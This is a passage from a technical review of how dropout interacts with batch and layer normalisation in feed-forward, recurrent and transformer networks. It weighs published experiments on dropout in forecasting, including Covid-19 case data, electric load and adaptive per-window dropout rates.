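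With a convolution between dropout and batch normalisation, the harm was smaller in three of the networks but slightly larger in ResNeXt. A convolution can reduce the mismatch because a weighted sum averages out some of the dropout noise. If k identical inputs with mean zero have equal weights, the variance in use is k/(k + c′) of the variance in training, with c′ = p/(1 − p). The same formula describes the shrinkage with repeated lags. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation in use is 82% of its training value with two inputs and 98% with 24. Li and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why the harm was smaller in the wider networks.

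They also proposed a gentler form of dropout, which multiplies each output by a random number between 1 − β and 1 + β. For units with mean zero, the variance shift depends only on the multiplier's variance, β²/3. Even at β = 0.5, this is the same variance as ordinary dropout at a rate of about 8%, so the shift is smaller because the method adds less noise, not because it adds a better kind.

### The order of layers

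The simplest advice is to put dropout after the last batch normalisation layer. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with p = 0.2, and error fell by about 0.2 percentage points in each of three large networks.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization*, looked for good positions for dropout inside residual blocks, trying eight in networks of 50 and 110 layers. Dropout improved accuracy at all three positions after a block's last normalisation, by up to 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-100, and reduced it at all five earlier positions. The worst position was on the main path, after the skip connection had rejoined it, where dropout cut the 110-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.5% to 18.3%.

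Dropout late in one block still comes before the normalisation in the next. It does less harm there because the skip connection adds values that have not passed through that block's dropout, which dilutes the extra variance. Even so, when Li and colleagues put dropout after the last normalisation in each PreResNet block, just before the final convolution, the error rose by 1.8 points at p = 0.5.

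Kim and colleagues also qualify the claim that widening a layer solves the problem. When the weights average zero, as at the start of training, the dropout noise grows with the signal, so a wider layer does not reduce the mismatch. A small forecasting network would usually avoid these problems by using a single dropout layer, placed between its last normalisation layer and its output. Layer normalisation cannot apply an outdated variance because it stores none from training.

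### Predicting a level

Variance shift does not necessarily bias a forecast. If the normalisation statistics are fixed and only linear layers follow, the forecast made with dropout switched off equals the average forecast over all dropout masks. Removing the dropout noise matters when a nonlinear function follows, because that function's average output depends on the spread of its inputs.

Suppose a ReLU receives the sum of two inputs, +1 and −1, with dropout at p = 0.5 on each. Dropout doubles the inputs it keeps, so there are four equally likely cases:

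| Inputs kept | Sum | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The average output in training is 0.5. In use the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0. Dropout keeps the average of the sum correct but not the average after the ReLU. The error always has the same direction, because the ReLU curves upwards and noise in its input can only raise its average output. The error also requires a weighted sum between dropout and the ReLU. Kim and colleagues prove that swapping dropout and the ReLU makes no difference when both act on the same unit.

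Suppose the shop's forecast is 40 times this output plus a constant, and sales average 1,000. Training sets the constant to 980, since 40 × 0.5 + 980 = 1,000. In use the output is 0, so the forecast is 980, which is 20 too low every month. A classification network is less affected because it predicts the class with the highest score. If every score drops by 20, the prediction stays the same, and unequal shifts change it only if a different class then scores highest.

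Batch normalisation can magnify the shift. If all windows give roughly these inputs, a normalisation layer after the ReLU stores a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. In use, it turns the ReLU's output of 0 into −0.58. With inputs of +0.1 and −0.1, the shift before normalisation would be only 0.05, but the standard deviation would shrink in proportion, so the normalised output would still be −0.58. The shop can detect such a bias by turning the masks off after training and checking whether its average error on the training windows is still close to zero. Adjusting the output constant corrects the average error, but not errors that vary from window to window. Putting dropout directly before a linear output layer avoids the problem, since no ReLU follows.

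Regression experiments give some support to placing dropout late in a network. *Reflash Dropout in Image Super-Resolution* (2021) studies networks that enlarge small images by predicting the brightness of every pixel. Dropout near the end of the network did no harm and somewhat improved results on images shrunk by a method absent from the training data.

Lathuilière and colleagues combined batch normalisation in VGG-16 with dropout (p = 0.5) in one or both of its wide, fully connected layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the median absolute error, in degrees for head angles and in pixels for the rest.

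| Task | No dropout | Dropout in both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Head angles | 4.47–4.60 | 3.37–3.48 |
| Facial landmarks | 2.55–2.70 | 2.27–2.42 |
| Body pose, 305 images | 4.83–5.44 | 4.91–5.59 |
| Body pose, about 25,000 images | 8.33–8.72 | 8.42–8.77 |

Adding dropout to a network with batch normalisation clearly helped on two tasks and made no clear difference on the other two, including the one with the fewest images. The combination is therefore not always harmful in regression. However, these were wide pretrained networks, in which a weighted sum can average out much of the dropout noise. Lathuilière and colleagues did not measure the shift caused by the ReLU, and that shift could still harm a small forecasting network trained from scratch. In the same experiments, layer normalisation had a lower error than batch normalisation on three of the four tasks.

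## Dropout and normalisation inside sequence models

Most of the networks discussed so far are feed-forward, meaning that they take in a whole example at once. A recurrent network reads a window one time step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. The state is a list of numbers, one per unit, that summarises what the network has read so far. In the simplest design, the state at step t is

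hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the new input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, and W and U are weights. Because the network applies the same weights U at every step, anything that dropout or normalisation does to the state builds up from month to month, and in the 2010s researchers had to adapt both techniques.

### How a fresh mask erases memory

If a unit has to hold one number and dropout draws a new mask for the state at every step, the number survives T steps with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. At p = 0.2, that is about 0.11 after ten steps. Dropout also divides by 1 − p at each step, so a number that survives all ten is 9.3 times too large. The average is correct, but the unit almost never holds a value close to it.

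Seasonal forecasts need this kind of memory. If the shop forecasts December from a window that ends in November, the network has to carry last December's sales through 11 steps. The chance that a single unit keeps the information is 31% at p = 0.1, 9% at p = 0.2 and 0.05% at p = 0.5. Real networks usually spread information over several units, so they lose less, but the noise still accumulates.

An LSTM has a second store, the memory cell, which it updates by

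cₜ = Fₜcₜ₋₁ + Iₜgₜ.

The forget gate Fₜ and the input gate Iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step, and gₜ is the new information. When Fₜ is close to 1 and Iₜ is close to 0, the cell keeps its value. Dropout on the state hₜ₋₁ disturbs these gates, while dropout on the cell directly erases the stored value.

### Dropout only between layers

Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, applied dropout only to the non-recurrent connections, which carry information into each layer from below and from the top layer to the output. In a network with L layers, information passes through dropout L + 1 times, however many time steps it travels. With one layer and p = 0.2, a signal that depends on a single unit at each stage gets through with probability 0.64, whether it is one month old or 24 months old.

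They tested this on Penn Treebank, the text collection Wei and colleagues later used to separate dropout's penalty from its noise. Perplexity fell from 114.5 to 78.4 with dropout, but the network with dropout had 1,500 units per layer and the one without had only 200, because larger networks overfitted without dropout. When other researchers trained the 1,500-unit network without dropout and stopped it early, its perplexity was 127.4. Dropout therefore made a large network usable, much as it did on the genetics data.

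Averaging ten of the small networks without dropout gave a perplexity of 80.0, almost as good as the single large network with dropout. On image captions, the average of ten networks without dropout had a lower perplexity (7.5) than one network with dropout (7.99). Zaremba and colleagues conclude that, on captions, dropout mainly makes a single model as good as an average of several. Training one network instead of several saves a lot of computing when the networks are large, but a shop can train ten small ones in about a minute.

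PyTorch, a widely used software library, follows this scheme only in part. The dropout setting of its built-in LSTM acts on the output of every layer except the last. The setting therefore does nothing in a one-layer LSTM, and a forecaster who wants dropout there has to add a separate dropout layer.

### One mask for the whole window

In *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) applied dropout to the recurrent connections too, but drew each mask once and kept it for every step. At p = 0.2, a unit has a 0.8 probability of staying on for the whole window, which lets it hold its value, and is otherwise off throughout. They based this on their Bayesian reading of dropout, in which switching off a unit amounts to setting its outgoing weights to zero. Because the network uses the same weights at every step, one random draw of the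 weights implies one mask.

Switching the masks off after training can bring the forgetting back. At p = 0.2, dropout multiplies the value of an active unit by 1.25 at every training step, so a recurrent weight of 0.8 holds the value steady. Without that rescaling after training, the same weight shrinks the value to 11% after ten steps. *Zoneout* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that this kind of fading occurs in a related method that masks an LSTM's memory cells. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the fading because it keeps the masks on. In Gal and Ghahramani's best language model, averaging 1,000 passes with the masks on lowered perplexity from 75.2 to 73.4, though averaging could also have helped in other ways.

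Part of Gal and Ghahramani's improvement came from dropping words. A language model stores a list of numbers for every word in its vocabulary, and this table can overfit. When they tested the method that masks memory cells, adding word dropout cut perplexity from 118.7 to 86.0. A network that takes sales figures as input has no such table, so it cannot gain from word dropout.

They also tried a smaller task that is closer to forecasting, predicting a film's numerical score from 200-word stretches of 5,000 reviews. Among the LSTMs, the one with a single mask per sequence had the lowest test error. Among gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, the single mask gave the lowest error at the end of training, but a network without dropout had reached a lower error after its second pass through the training data. Choosing that pass by test error makes the network without dropout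 look better than it would in practice, but the result suggests that early stopping may do as well as recurrent dropout when data are scarce.

A repeated mask drops the same input variables at every time step. The shop has only one variable, so input dropout at p = 0.2 would blank the entire window a fifth of the time, or about 17 of the 85 windows in each pass. If the shop uses this method, it should not apply dropout to the inputs.

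### Keeping old values and dropping weights

At each step, zoneout gives every unit some probability of keeping its previous value, where dropout would set it to zero. Otherwise the unit updates as usual, so the noise never erases a stored number. After training, the network uses the corresponding weighted average of the old and new values. In character prediction on Penn Treebank, the best rates were 50% for memory cells and only 5% for the hidden state. Zoneout lowered the loss from 1.356 to 1.252 bits per character, compared with 1.286 for a method that drops only the updates to memory cells. In word prediction, zoneout alone was not competitive, and Krueger and colleagues added it to the between-layer dropout of 2014. Zoneout can also block new information. A unit that keeps its old value at the last step ignores the latest month, which is often the most useful one for a forecast.

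Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, dropped individual recurrent weights instead of units. They set half of the weights in U to zero before each training pass and kept them at zero for every time step. This works with fast built-in LSTM code, which usually does not let the user change what happens between steps.

Recurrent weights make up most of a small LSTM's parameters. In a model with six units and one input series, they account for 144 of the 199 parameters. Dropout between layers doesn't mask these weights directly, although they may be where a small forecaster overfits most.

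The table gives test perplexities on Penn Treebank.

| Method | New random draw | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, 1,500 units per layer, early stopping | – | 127.4 |
| Between layers only (Zaremba and colleagues) | Every step | 78.4 |
| The same, plus zoneout (Krueger and colleagues) | Every step | 77.4 |
| Inputs, outputs and state (Gal and Ghahramani) | Once per sequence | 73.4 |
| Recurrent weights, plus other changes (Merity and colleagues) | Once per pass | 57.3 |

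Adding dropout between layers accounts for most of the total fall, and zoneout adds little to it. Gal and Ghahramani also tuned weight decay, and Merity and colleagues changed the network's size, the training method and several other regularisers, so the last two rows do not measure the effect of recurrent dropout alone.

### Batch normalisation across time steps

Batch normalisation has a different problem in recurrent networks because the distribution of the hidden state changes between time steps. The state starts at zero and takes several steps to settle, so its mean and variance at step 2 can differ a lot from those at step 20.

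Laurent, Pereyra and colleagues (2015), in *Batch Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks*, first normalised the whole weighted sum, Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁, at each step, which did not help training. They then normalised only the input part, Wxₜ, and trained three sizes of LSTM on Penn Treebank. The table gives the best perplexity each network reached at any point.

| LSTM | Training, without | Training, with | Validation, without | Validation, with |
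|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.5 | 62.5 | 119.2 | 120.9 |
| Medium | 49.1 | 41.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Large | 49.3 | 35.0 | 81.8 | 97.4 |

Batch normalisation improved the fit to the training data in all three networks but made validation results worse. These validation results are the best each network reached, so early stopping would not have removed the disadvantage. On a speech task, batch normalisation made training up to about twice as fast but again increased overfitting.

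The result fits Bjorck and colleagues' account, in which batch normalisation improves generalisation mostly through higher learning rates. Laurent and colleagues could not raise the learning rate because doing so disrupted the parts of the network without normalisation.

Cooijmans, Ballas and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Batch Normalization*, got batch normalisation to work on the recurrent part. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the learned scale γ started at 1, so they started it at 0.1. Many recurrent networks use tanh, whose slope is close to zero for large inputs. If the inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the average slope is about 0.61, and multiplying by that slope at each of 24 steps leaves roughly 0.000006 of the gradient. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average slope is 0.99 and about 79% remains. This rough calculation ignores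 the weights, but it agrees with their measurements, in which the gradient vanished quickly for large γ and stayed nearly constant for small γ.

They also needed separate statistics for every time step, because averaging them over time made results much worse. For sequences longer than any in training, they reused the last step's statistics. On character prediction with Penn Treebank, the loss fell from 1.38 to 1.32 bits per character. In a harder memory test, where an LSTM had to recognise MNIST digits from pixels presented one at a time in scrambled order, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 95.4%.

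On this scrambled-digit task, Krueger and colleagues also report an error of 6.9% with zoneout, 4.6% with recurrent batch normalisation and 4.1% with both. So normalisation and random noise can work together in a recurrent network, at least when the noise does not set units to zero.

A forecaster with one short series would have trouble estimating the means and variances for batch normalisation. Cooijmans and colleagues' design normalises 54 quantities at each step of a six-unit LSTM. Over 24 steps, it stores 1,296 means and 1,296 variances, all estimated from the same 85 overlapping windows.

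Steps where all examples are alike cause another problem. When the pixels arrived in their normal order, the first hundred or so were nearly always black, so the variance across the batch was zero. Dividing by almost zero made the gradient explode, and Cooijmans and colleagues had to add noise to the initial state. Solar farm output could cause the same problem if every window starts at midnight.

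### Why transformers use layer normalisation

In a sequence model, layer normalisation normalises each time step of each example separately. *Layer Normalization* introduced the method in 2016, giving the variable length of sequences as a reason. The paper reports that the method sped up training and improved generalisation in several recurrent networks.

Differences in sentence length make batch normalisation difficult. In a batch of four sentences with 5, 8, 12 and 30 words, only one sentence is left from the 13th word onwards, so batch normalisation fails there as it does with any batch of one. Programs fill the shorter sentences with blanks, but including the blanks would distort the statistics. Laurent and colleagues solved this for speech by pooling all real time steps from all sequences. They could not do so when the network had to predict the next word or character, because the pooled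 mean would have included the text to be predicted.

Transformers inherited layer normalisation from this period. Instead of passing a state from step to step, they use attention, which updates the numbers for each position with a weighted average over other positions. Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, explains that layer normalisation first became popular because it worked better in recurrent networks, and that it suits transformers because it treats every position independently and so works for sequences of any length. Variable length is probably not the whole reason, since researchers often train language models on pieces of equal length, as Cooijmans and colleagues did when they cut Penn Treebank into pieces of 100 characters.

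A transformer has no recurrent state, so fresh dropout masks cannot erase a memory step by step. The number of times dropout affects a signal depends on the number of layers, not the length of the window. The original transformer, introduced by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues in 2017, used p = 0.1 in its standard version. It applied dropout to the input representations and to the output of each attention or feed-forward block. The skip connection then added the block's input to that output, and layer normalisation followed.

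In that position, batch normalisation would suffer from variance shift. Layer normalisation does not, but a small mismatch between training and inference remains, because dropout noise makes up part of its output only during training. If the block's input and output have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the signal is only about 3% larger at inference for a dropout rate of p = 0.1.

Many programs also apply dropout to the attention weights. Suppose a forecasting transformer puts a weight of 0.9 on the same month last year. At p = 0.1, dropout removes that month in one training pass out of ten, and the model has to forecast from the other months. In the remaining passes, rescaling raises the weight to 1.0.

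### Forecasting windows of fixed length

The argument against batch normalisation based on varying sentence lengths mostly doesn't apply to forecasting. If every window has a look-back of 24 months, each time step has the same number of values in the batch, and no window extends past the last step with stored statistics. The problem does arise in a global model if some products have only a few months of history and the retailer fills the gaps with zeros.

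Sliding windows also make the inputs similar at every step. Over the shop's 85 training windows, the first look-back position covers months 1–85 and the last covers months 24–108. Without a strong trend, these two sets have similar means and variances, so pooling statistics over steps is reasonable for the input part. The recurrent part still needs separate statistics for each step, because its state starts at zero in every window.

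Pooling over time is safe if the network receives the whole look-back window before it forecasts. Some forecasters instead train the network to predict the next value at every step. Pooling would then leak later values into earlier predictions, as in a language model.

Layer normalisation still has its other advantages, working with small batches and storing no statistics, but it is poorly suited to very small networks. Applying it directly to a single input series would turn every value into zero. With two units, the normalised values are always 1 and −1, so the only information left is which unit was larger. With six units, more information remains, but normalisation still removes their common level and overall scale at every step.

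The argument about fresh masks applies fully to a recurrent forecaster, because even with fixed windows, information from last December must pass through every monthly step to reach the forecast for next December. It does not apply to an MLP that reads all 24 months at once.

Bianchi, Maiorino and colleagues (2017), in *An overview and comparative analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks*, forecast electricity and telecommunications load. They say that naive dropout in recurrent layers generally performs badly, and they use Gal and Ghahramani's repeated mask instead, which they note regularises slightly less.

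Christodoulides, Deliparaschos and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Gated Recurrent Unit Variants for Real-Time Channel Prediction*, forecast the properties of simulated radio channels from fixed-length windows. Their GRUs have one recurrent layer, with dropout only on the inputs and a fresh mask at every step, so the 2014 approach is still in use. Like Zaremba and colleagues, they avoid masking the recurrent connections because it can break continuity over time. They choose p on validation data, together with the number of units, learning rate, batch size and window length. They standardise the inputs once, using the training data's mean and standard deviation, and use no batch or layer normalisation inside the network.

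Christodoulides and colleagues note that their masks are designed to remove individual variables but never a whole time step. The shop has only one series, so the same method would remove whole months. After the usual rescaling of inputs, a zero stands for average sales, so dropout at p = 0.2 would set about five of the 24 months to the average and move the rest 25% further from the mean than they really were.

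## Evidence on dropout in forecasting

Few published experiments train the same forecasting network with and without dropout, and even fewer vary the amount of data. The results range from a 23% lower error to networks that failed to learn anything, so it matters what each experiment tested.

### From 28 to 392 days of Covid-19 data

Carpenter, Luo and Wang (2021) ran the closest test of whether dropout helps more on short series, in *The effects of regularisation on RNN models for time series forecasting*. They trained a GRU with one layer of 20 units on daily counts of confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries in 187 locations, mostly countries. The network forecast the next 28 days for every location. They repeated the test with 14 lengths of history, from 28 to 392 days in steps of 28, and trained ten networks for each version. The table gives the percentage change in RMSE from adding dropout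 at p = 0.2.

| Training days | 28 | 56 | 84 | 112 | 140 | 168 | 196 | 224 | 252 | 280 | 308 | 336 | 364 | 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in RMSE (%) | −23.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 | −3.9 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −3.7 | −3.6 | −6.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −2.6 | +0.1 | +3.7 |

With 28 days of data, dropout cut the RMSE from 494 to 379. Across the other 13 tests, the average change was −1.6%, and with the longest history dropout made the forecasts slightly worse. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that networks trained on less data depend more on a regulariser, and that dropout can do harm with longer series.

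The results at the two ends of the table fit this conclusion better than those in the middle. Dropout gave no gain with 56 days of history, and its second-largest gain came with 252 days. Leaving out the first test, dropout reduced the error by an average of 1.7% in the six tests with shorter histories and 1.4% in the seven with longer ones. The evidence for a larger benefit on small data therefore comes almost entirely from one test out of 14.

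That test was unusual in its timing as well as its length. Its training data began on 4 February 2020, when most countries had recorded few cases or none, and the forecasts were for April, during the first wave. The network therefore had to predict an epidemic unlike almost anything in its training data. Dropout may have helped because the history was short or because of the phase of the pandemic. The two explanations cannot be separated, because later cut-off dates always came with more training data. Training on only the last 28 days before each of the 14 cut-off dates would have separated them.

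The 28-day test also had more data than 28 days of a single series would provide. One global model learned from all 187 locations, which gave it 5,236 daily values for each variable. The results are therefore much more informative about the retailer with a thousand products than about a shop with a single series.

Carpenter and colleagues chose the GRU with dropout from 12 combinations of network and regulariser using the same tests that they report, so its advantage is probably somewhat overstated. They tried the competing regularisers, penalties on absolute and squared weights, only at a strength of 0.01, and a better setting might have given a lower error than dropout. The RMSE is an average over locations of very different sizes, so it mostly reflects the errors for large countries. Dropout had the lower error in 10 of the 14 tests. If dropout made no difference and the tests were independent,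 a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

### Networks with little overfitting to fix

Dropout did much worse at forecasting electric load. In *Comparison of the Effect of Regularization Techniques and Lookback Window Length*, Kahraman, Hou and colleagues (2022) tested five regularisers on four kinds of network, using 277 days of data at 15-minute intervals. Each network forecast the next value from the previous six hours of data. The table gives the MSE on test data.

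| Network | No regulariser | Dropout | Best other regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 3,185 | 20,725 | 2,754 (early stopping) |
| MLP | 2,084 | 20,725 | 1,655 (weight decay) |
| LSTM | 1,205 | 242,222 | 1,211 (noise added in training) |
| Convolutional and LSTM combined | 5,807 | 242,810 | 1,462 (early stopping) |

Dropout multiplied the test error by at least six in every network, and by about 200 in the LSTM. Kahraman and colleagues explain that the networks were not overfitting much without dropout. The convolutional network, for example, had a slightly higher error on the training data than on the test data. With dropout, the training errors rose almost as much as the test errors, which is a sign of underfitting.

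The size of the damage is hard to trust. In the LSTM and the combined network, r² with dropout was about −0.6 even on the training data, which is worse than always forecasting the average load. These networks had failed to train, and the LSTM did even worse with weight decay. Kahraman and colleagues do not state the dropout rate or which layers they applied it to. The dropout results for the convolutional network and the MLP are also identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error.

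One possible cause is the shift in level described earlier, which occurs when dropout comes before a weighted sum and a ReLU. All four networks had several ReLU layers of 24 to 64 units, and the shift could have built up from layer to layer. This can't be confirmed from the published numbers. A forecaster can detect such a failure by checking the training error with the masks off, as described earlier.

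Dropout also cannot help much when the training data differ systematically from the series to be forecast. In *Adaptive County Level COVID-19 Forecast Models*, Doe, Seekins and colleagues (2020) wanted to forecast cases in every US county early in the pandemic, when little real data existed. They trained an LSTM with about a million weights on 1,024 simulated epidemics. Without dropout, the network did as well on 16 more simulated epidemics as on its training data, so it was not overfitting the simulations. Adding dropout raised the error on the 16 by 13%.

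The network then forecast the real epidemic for the last two weeks of May 2020. Its county-level MSE was 17.8 million without dropout and 18.2 million with it, compared with 0.108 million for the naïve forecast. The network had learned the simulator well, but the simulator represented the real epidemic poorly. Combining dropout with penalties for negative case counts and for county forecasts that did not add up to the national one lowered the MSE to 11.5 million, still about 100 times that of the naïve forecast.

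At the national level, dropout improved the forecast, which beat the naïve one from the fifth day onwards. But this was a single two-week forecast of one total, so luck could easily explain the improvement. Doe and colleagues got better county forecasts from a different design trained on real cases. The versions they list had between about 11,000 and 36,000 weights, and the median version had an MSE 30% below that of the naïve forecast. This design also used dropout, so the improvement came from the data and the structure of the network.

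### Setting the rate from the noise in each window

A fixed rate treats a smooth window and a noisy one alike. In Mori and Mignacco's theory, noisier labels justify heavier dropout, so a forecaster might want to drop more units when a window is noisy. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DropoutTS*, do this by estimating the noise in each look-back window and giving every window its own dropout rate. The method works as follows:

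1. Fit a straight line to the window and subtract it.
2. Split what remains into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform, and put their strengths on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1.
3. Keep the strong frequencies and suppress the weak ones. The cut-off depends on how evenly the strength is spread over the frequencies.
4. Rebuild the window from the frequencies that remain and add the straight line back. The mean absolute difference from the original window is the noise score.
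5. Rescale the scores in the batch so that the cleanest window has s = 0 and the noisiest has s = 1, and convert each score to a dropout rate.

The third step measures evenness by dividing the geometric mean of the strengths by their ordinary mean. Four equal strengths give 1, the value for pure noise. Strengths of 16, 1, 1 and 1 have a geometric mean of 2 and an ordinary mean of 4.75, which gives 0.42. A clean wave with a single frequency gives a value near 0.

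The formula for the dropout rate is

p = 0.05 + 0.45 × tanh(s × ln(1 + e^γ)),

where γ sets how quickly the rate rises with the noise. Training adjusts γ and three parameters of the frequency filter along with the network's weights. With the recommended starting value of γ = 1, the cleanest window in a batch has a rate of 0.05, a window halfway up the scale 0.31 and the noisiest 0.44. Since the scale is relative, the cleanest window gets light dropout even if every window in the batch is noisy, and the same window can get a different rate in a different batch.

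The method assumes that real patterns consist of a few strong frequencies and that noise is spread thinly over all frequencies. Zhong and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for random walks. The method may also work poorly on short monthly windows. In a look-back of 24 months, a sharp peak every December spreads its strength equally over six of the twelve frequencies above zero, so an important seasonal pattern looks less regular than a smooth wave. The hotel's towel order spreads evenly over all twelve, and the method would correctly treat it as noise.

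Zhong and colleagues tested the parts of the method on simulated series with five levels of noise. The full method had an average MSE of 1.076, 7% lower than the 1.159 for a fixed dropout rate of 0.1. All six incomplete or simplified versions they tried did worse than the fixed rate.

| Version | Average MSE |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.076 |
| Fixed rate of 0.1 | 1.159 |
| Without the logarithmic scale | 1.308 |
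| Without the trend, scale and evenness steps | 1.514 |
| Without the evenness measure | 1.520 |
| With a line through the first and last values only | 1.574 |
| Without removing the trend | 1.642 |

Removing the trend matters because a Fourier transform treats the window as if it repeated forever. If sales rise over the window, there is a sudden drop where its end meets its beginning, and this drop looks like noise at many frequencies. The network would then get heavy dropout on the windows that show growth, so a poor estimate of the noise can be worse than none.

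The scores in this test are erratic. The version without the trend, scale and evenness steps had an MSE of 0.633 at one noise level and between 1.67 and 1.91 at the four others, while the full method's MSE was at least 0.99 at every level. Nothing in the design explains why removing these steps would lower the error so much at one noise level, so results probably vary between runs by far more than the 7% difference between the full method and the fixed rate.

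On two real datasets, the adaptive rates averaged 0.27 and 0.33, roughly three times the fixed rate of 0.1 used for comparison. Part of the improvement may therefore come from using more dropout, regardless of which windows receive it. Comparing the method with a fixed rate of 0.3, or with the same rates assigned to windows at random, would show how much the noise estimate contributes.

### Adaptive dropout with a tenth of the data

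Zhong and colleagues also trained PatchTST, a transformer that cuts each window into short segments, on different shares of the Illness data. The look-back was 24 weeks, and the errors are averages over horizons of 24 to 60 weeks. They compared DropoutTS with the network's usual settings, not dropout with no dropout.

| Share of training data | MAE, usual | MAE, adaptive | MSE, usual | MSE, adaptive |
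|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.333 | 1.295 | 4.185 | 4.074 |
| 25% | 1.156 | 1.144 | 3.201 | 3.195 |
| 50% | 1.116 | 1.106 | 3.143 | 3.169 |
| 75% | 1.111 | 1.096 | 3.169 | 3.128 |
| 100% | 1.110 | 1.098 | 3.322 | 3.126 |

Adaptive dropout reduced MAE most with a tenth of the data, by 2.9%. It reduced MSE most with all the data, by 5.9%, and increased it slightly with half. Zhong and colleagues emphasise the MAE result as evidence that the method prevents a network from memorising noise when data are scarce, but the MSE figures do not support this reading.

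The differences are also small compared with other variation in the table. With the usual settings, increasing the training data from 50% to 100% raised the MSE by 5.7%, about as much as the best gain from adaptive dropout. More data should not normally make forecasts worse, and the test period has fewer than four winters, so much of this increase is probably chance. The clearest effect in the table came from increasing the training data from 10% to 25%, which cut the MAE by 13%, over four times the gain from adaptive dropout at 10%.

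It is also unclear how little data the 10% condition used. A tenth of the 676 training weeks is 68 weeks, but a single window with a 24-week look-back and a 60-week horizon needs 84. Zhong and colleagues must therefore have kept a tenth of the windows, but they do not say which ones. If those windows were spread over the whole period, the training data still covered all 13 winters, and the test would be much easier than forecasting from a single year.

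Comparisons between datasets give somewhat better support for a benefit when data is scarce. With all the training data, adaptive dropout lowered the MSE on Illness by between 0.3% and 19.4% in all six networks tested. On ETTm2, which has about 60 times as many time steps, it made no difference in four of the six. Three newer networks improved by 3% to 9% on Illness and by at most 0.2% on the hourly series ETTh1, although one of them had a 1% higher MAE on Illness. But these datasets differ in much more than size. Zhong and colleagues also tuned γ for the adaptive version but kept each network's original settings, which favours the adaptive version.

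The choice of network mattered more than how the dropout rate was set. TimesNet, a convolutional network, improved most on Illness, with its MSE falling from 6.05 to 4.87, but this was still higher than the 3.32 that PatchTST scored with its usual dropout. In a separate test on Illness, adaptive dropout alone cut the MSE from 8.04 to 7.34, leaving out time points that another method flagged as unreliable cut it to 6.46, and doing both cut it to 6.34.

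### Dropping whole covariates

Many forecasters also use other series, called covariates, such as temperature forecasts or a calendar of promotions. These can be wrong or missing on the day of the forecast. In *Exogenous Dropout*, Hu and Ai (2026) trained networks to handle this by dropping whole covariates. At each training step, they set each covariate to zero with probability p, over its entire length including its known future values, and divided the others by 1 − p. They left the history of the series being forecast intact.

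This method removes the whole temperature forecast, so the network has to learn to make a reasonable forecast without it. Unlike dropout on single values, it never removes last December's sales from the window. In a linear model, it also shrinks the weights on the covariates, much as in the earlier example with repeated lags, so the forecast depends more on the sales history.

Hu and Ai tested five networks on hourly electricity prices from five markets, daily water levels in a Chilean reservoir and weather measurements taken every 10 minutes. They compared each network with a version of PatchTST that ignored covariates. At test time they left the covariates unchanged, added noise as large as their normal variation, shifted them in time or set them all to zero. Dropout with p = 0.3 lowered the error in 39 of the 45 comparisons with damaged covariates. Setting all covariates to zero favours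 dropout by design, because it is a more extreme version of what the networks saw in training, but the noise and time-shift tests do not have this bias.

With clean covariates, dropout raised the error in 9 of 15 comparisons. It therefore mainly protects against bad inputs, and there is little sign that it reduces ordinary overfitting. The table shows how the dropout rate affected DAG, the most accurate network in the study. The figures are percentage differences in MSE from the network without covariates, so negative numbers mean the covariates helped.

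| Dropout rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, clean | −27.5 | −27.5 | −26.1 | −24.2 | −21.9 |
| Prices, noisy | +32.2 | +17.3 | +3.4 | −2.8 | −6.2 |
| Reservoir, clean | −19.7 | −20.5 | −21.5 | −19.8 | −17.3 |
| Reservoir, noisy | −13.4 | −15.7 | −16.8 | −17.1 | −15.8 |
| Weather, clean | −43.8 | −42.4 | −39.2 | −34.8 | −31.3 |
| Weather, noisy | −10.3 | −11.8 | −12.3 | −11.3 | −8.0 |

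For electricity prices, a dropout rate of 0.3 removed nearly all the damage from noisy covariates and reduced accuracy only slightly when they were clean. That loss is worth accepting if the covariates often fail, but not if they never do. In the weather networks, dropout reduced accuracy on clean covariates more and protected less against noise.

The reservoir dataset has the fewest observations, about 2,400 days for training, and is the only one on which moderate dropout made DAG more accurate with clean covariates, by about 2% at p = 0.3. TimeXer, a transformer, improved by nearly 8% on the reservoir and hardly changed on the other two datasets. Covariate dropout may also limit overfitting when data are scarce, which would explain these results. But Hu and Ai's own network got slightly worse on the reservoir, and they did not vary the length of any series, so the differences between datasets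 may have nothing to do with size.

Covariate dropout does not apply to a shop that forecasts without covariates. If the shop adds a promotion calendar, marking months with a promotion as 1 and others as 0, covariate dropout at p = 0.3 hides the calendar in 30% of training passes and scales the 1s to 1.43 in the rest. This protects the forecasts against a missing calendar, but the shop does not need that protection if the calendar is always available and correct.

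### The rates in published forecasters

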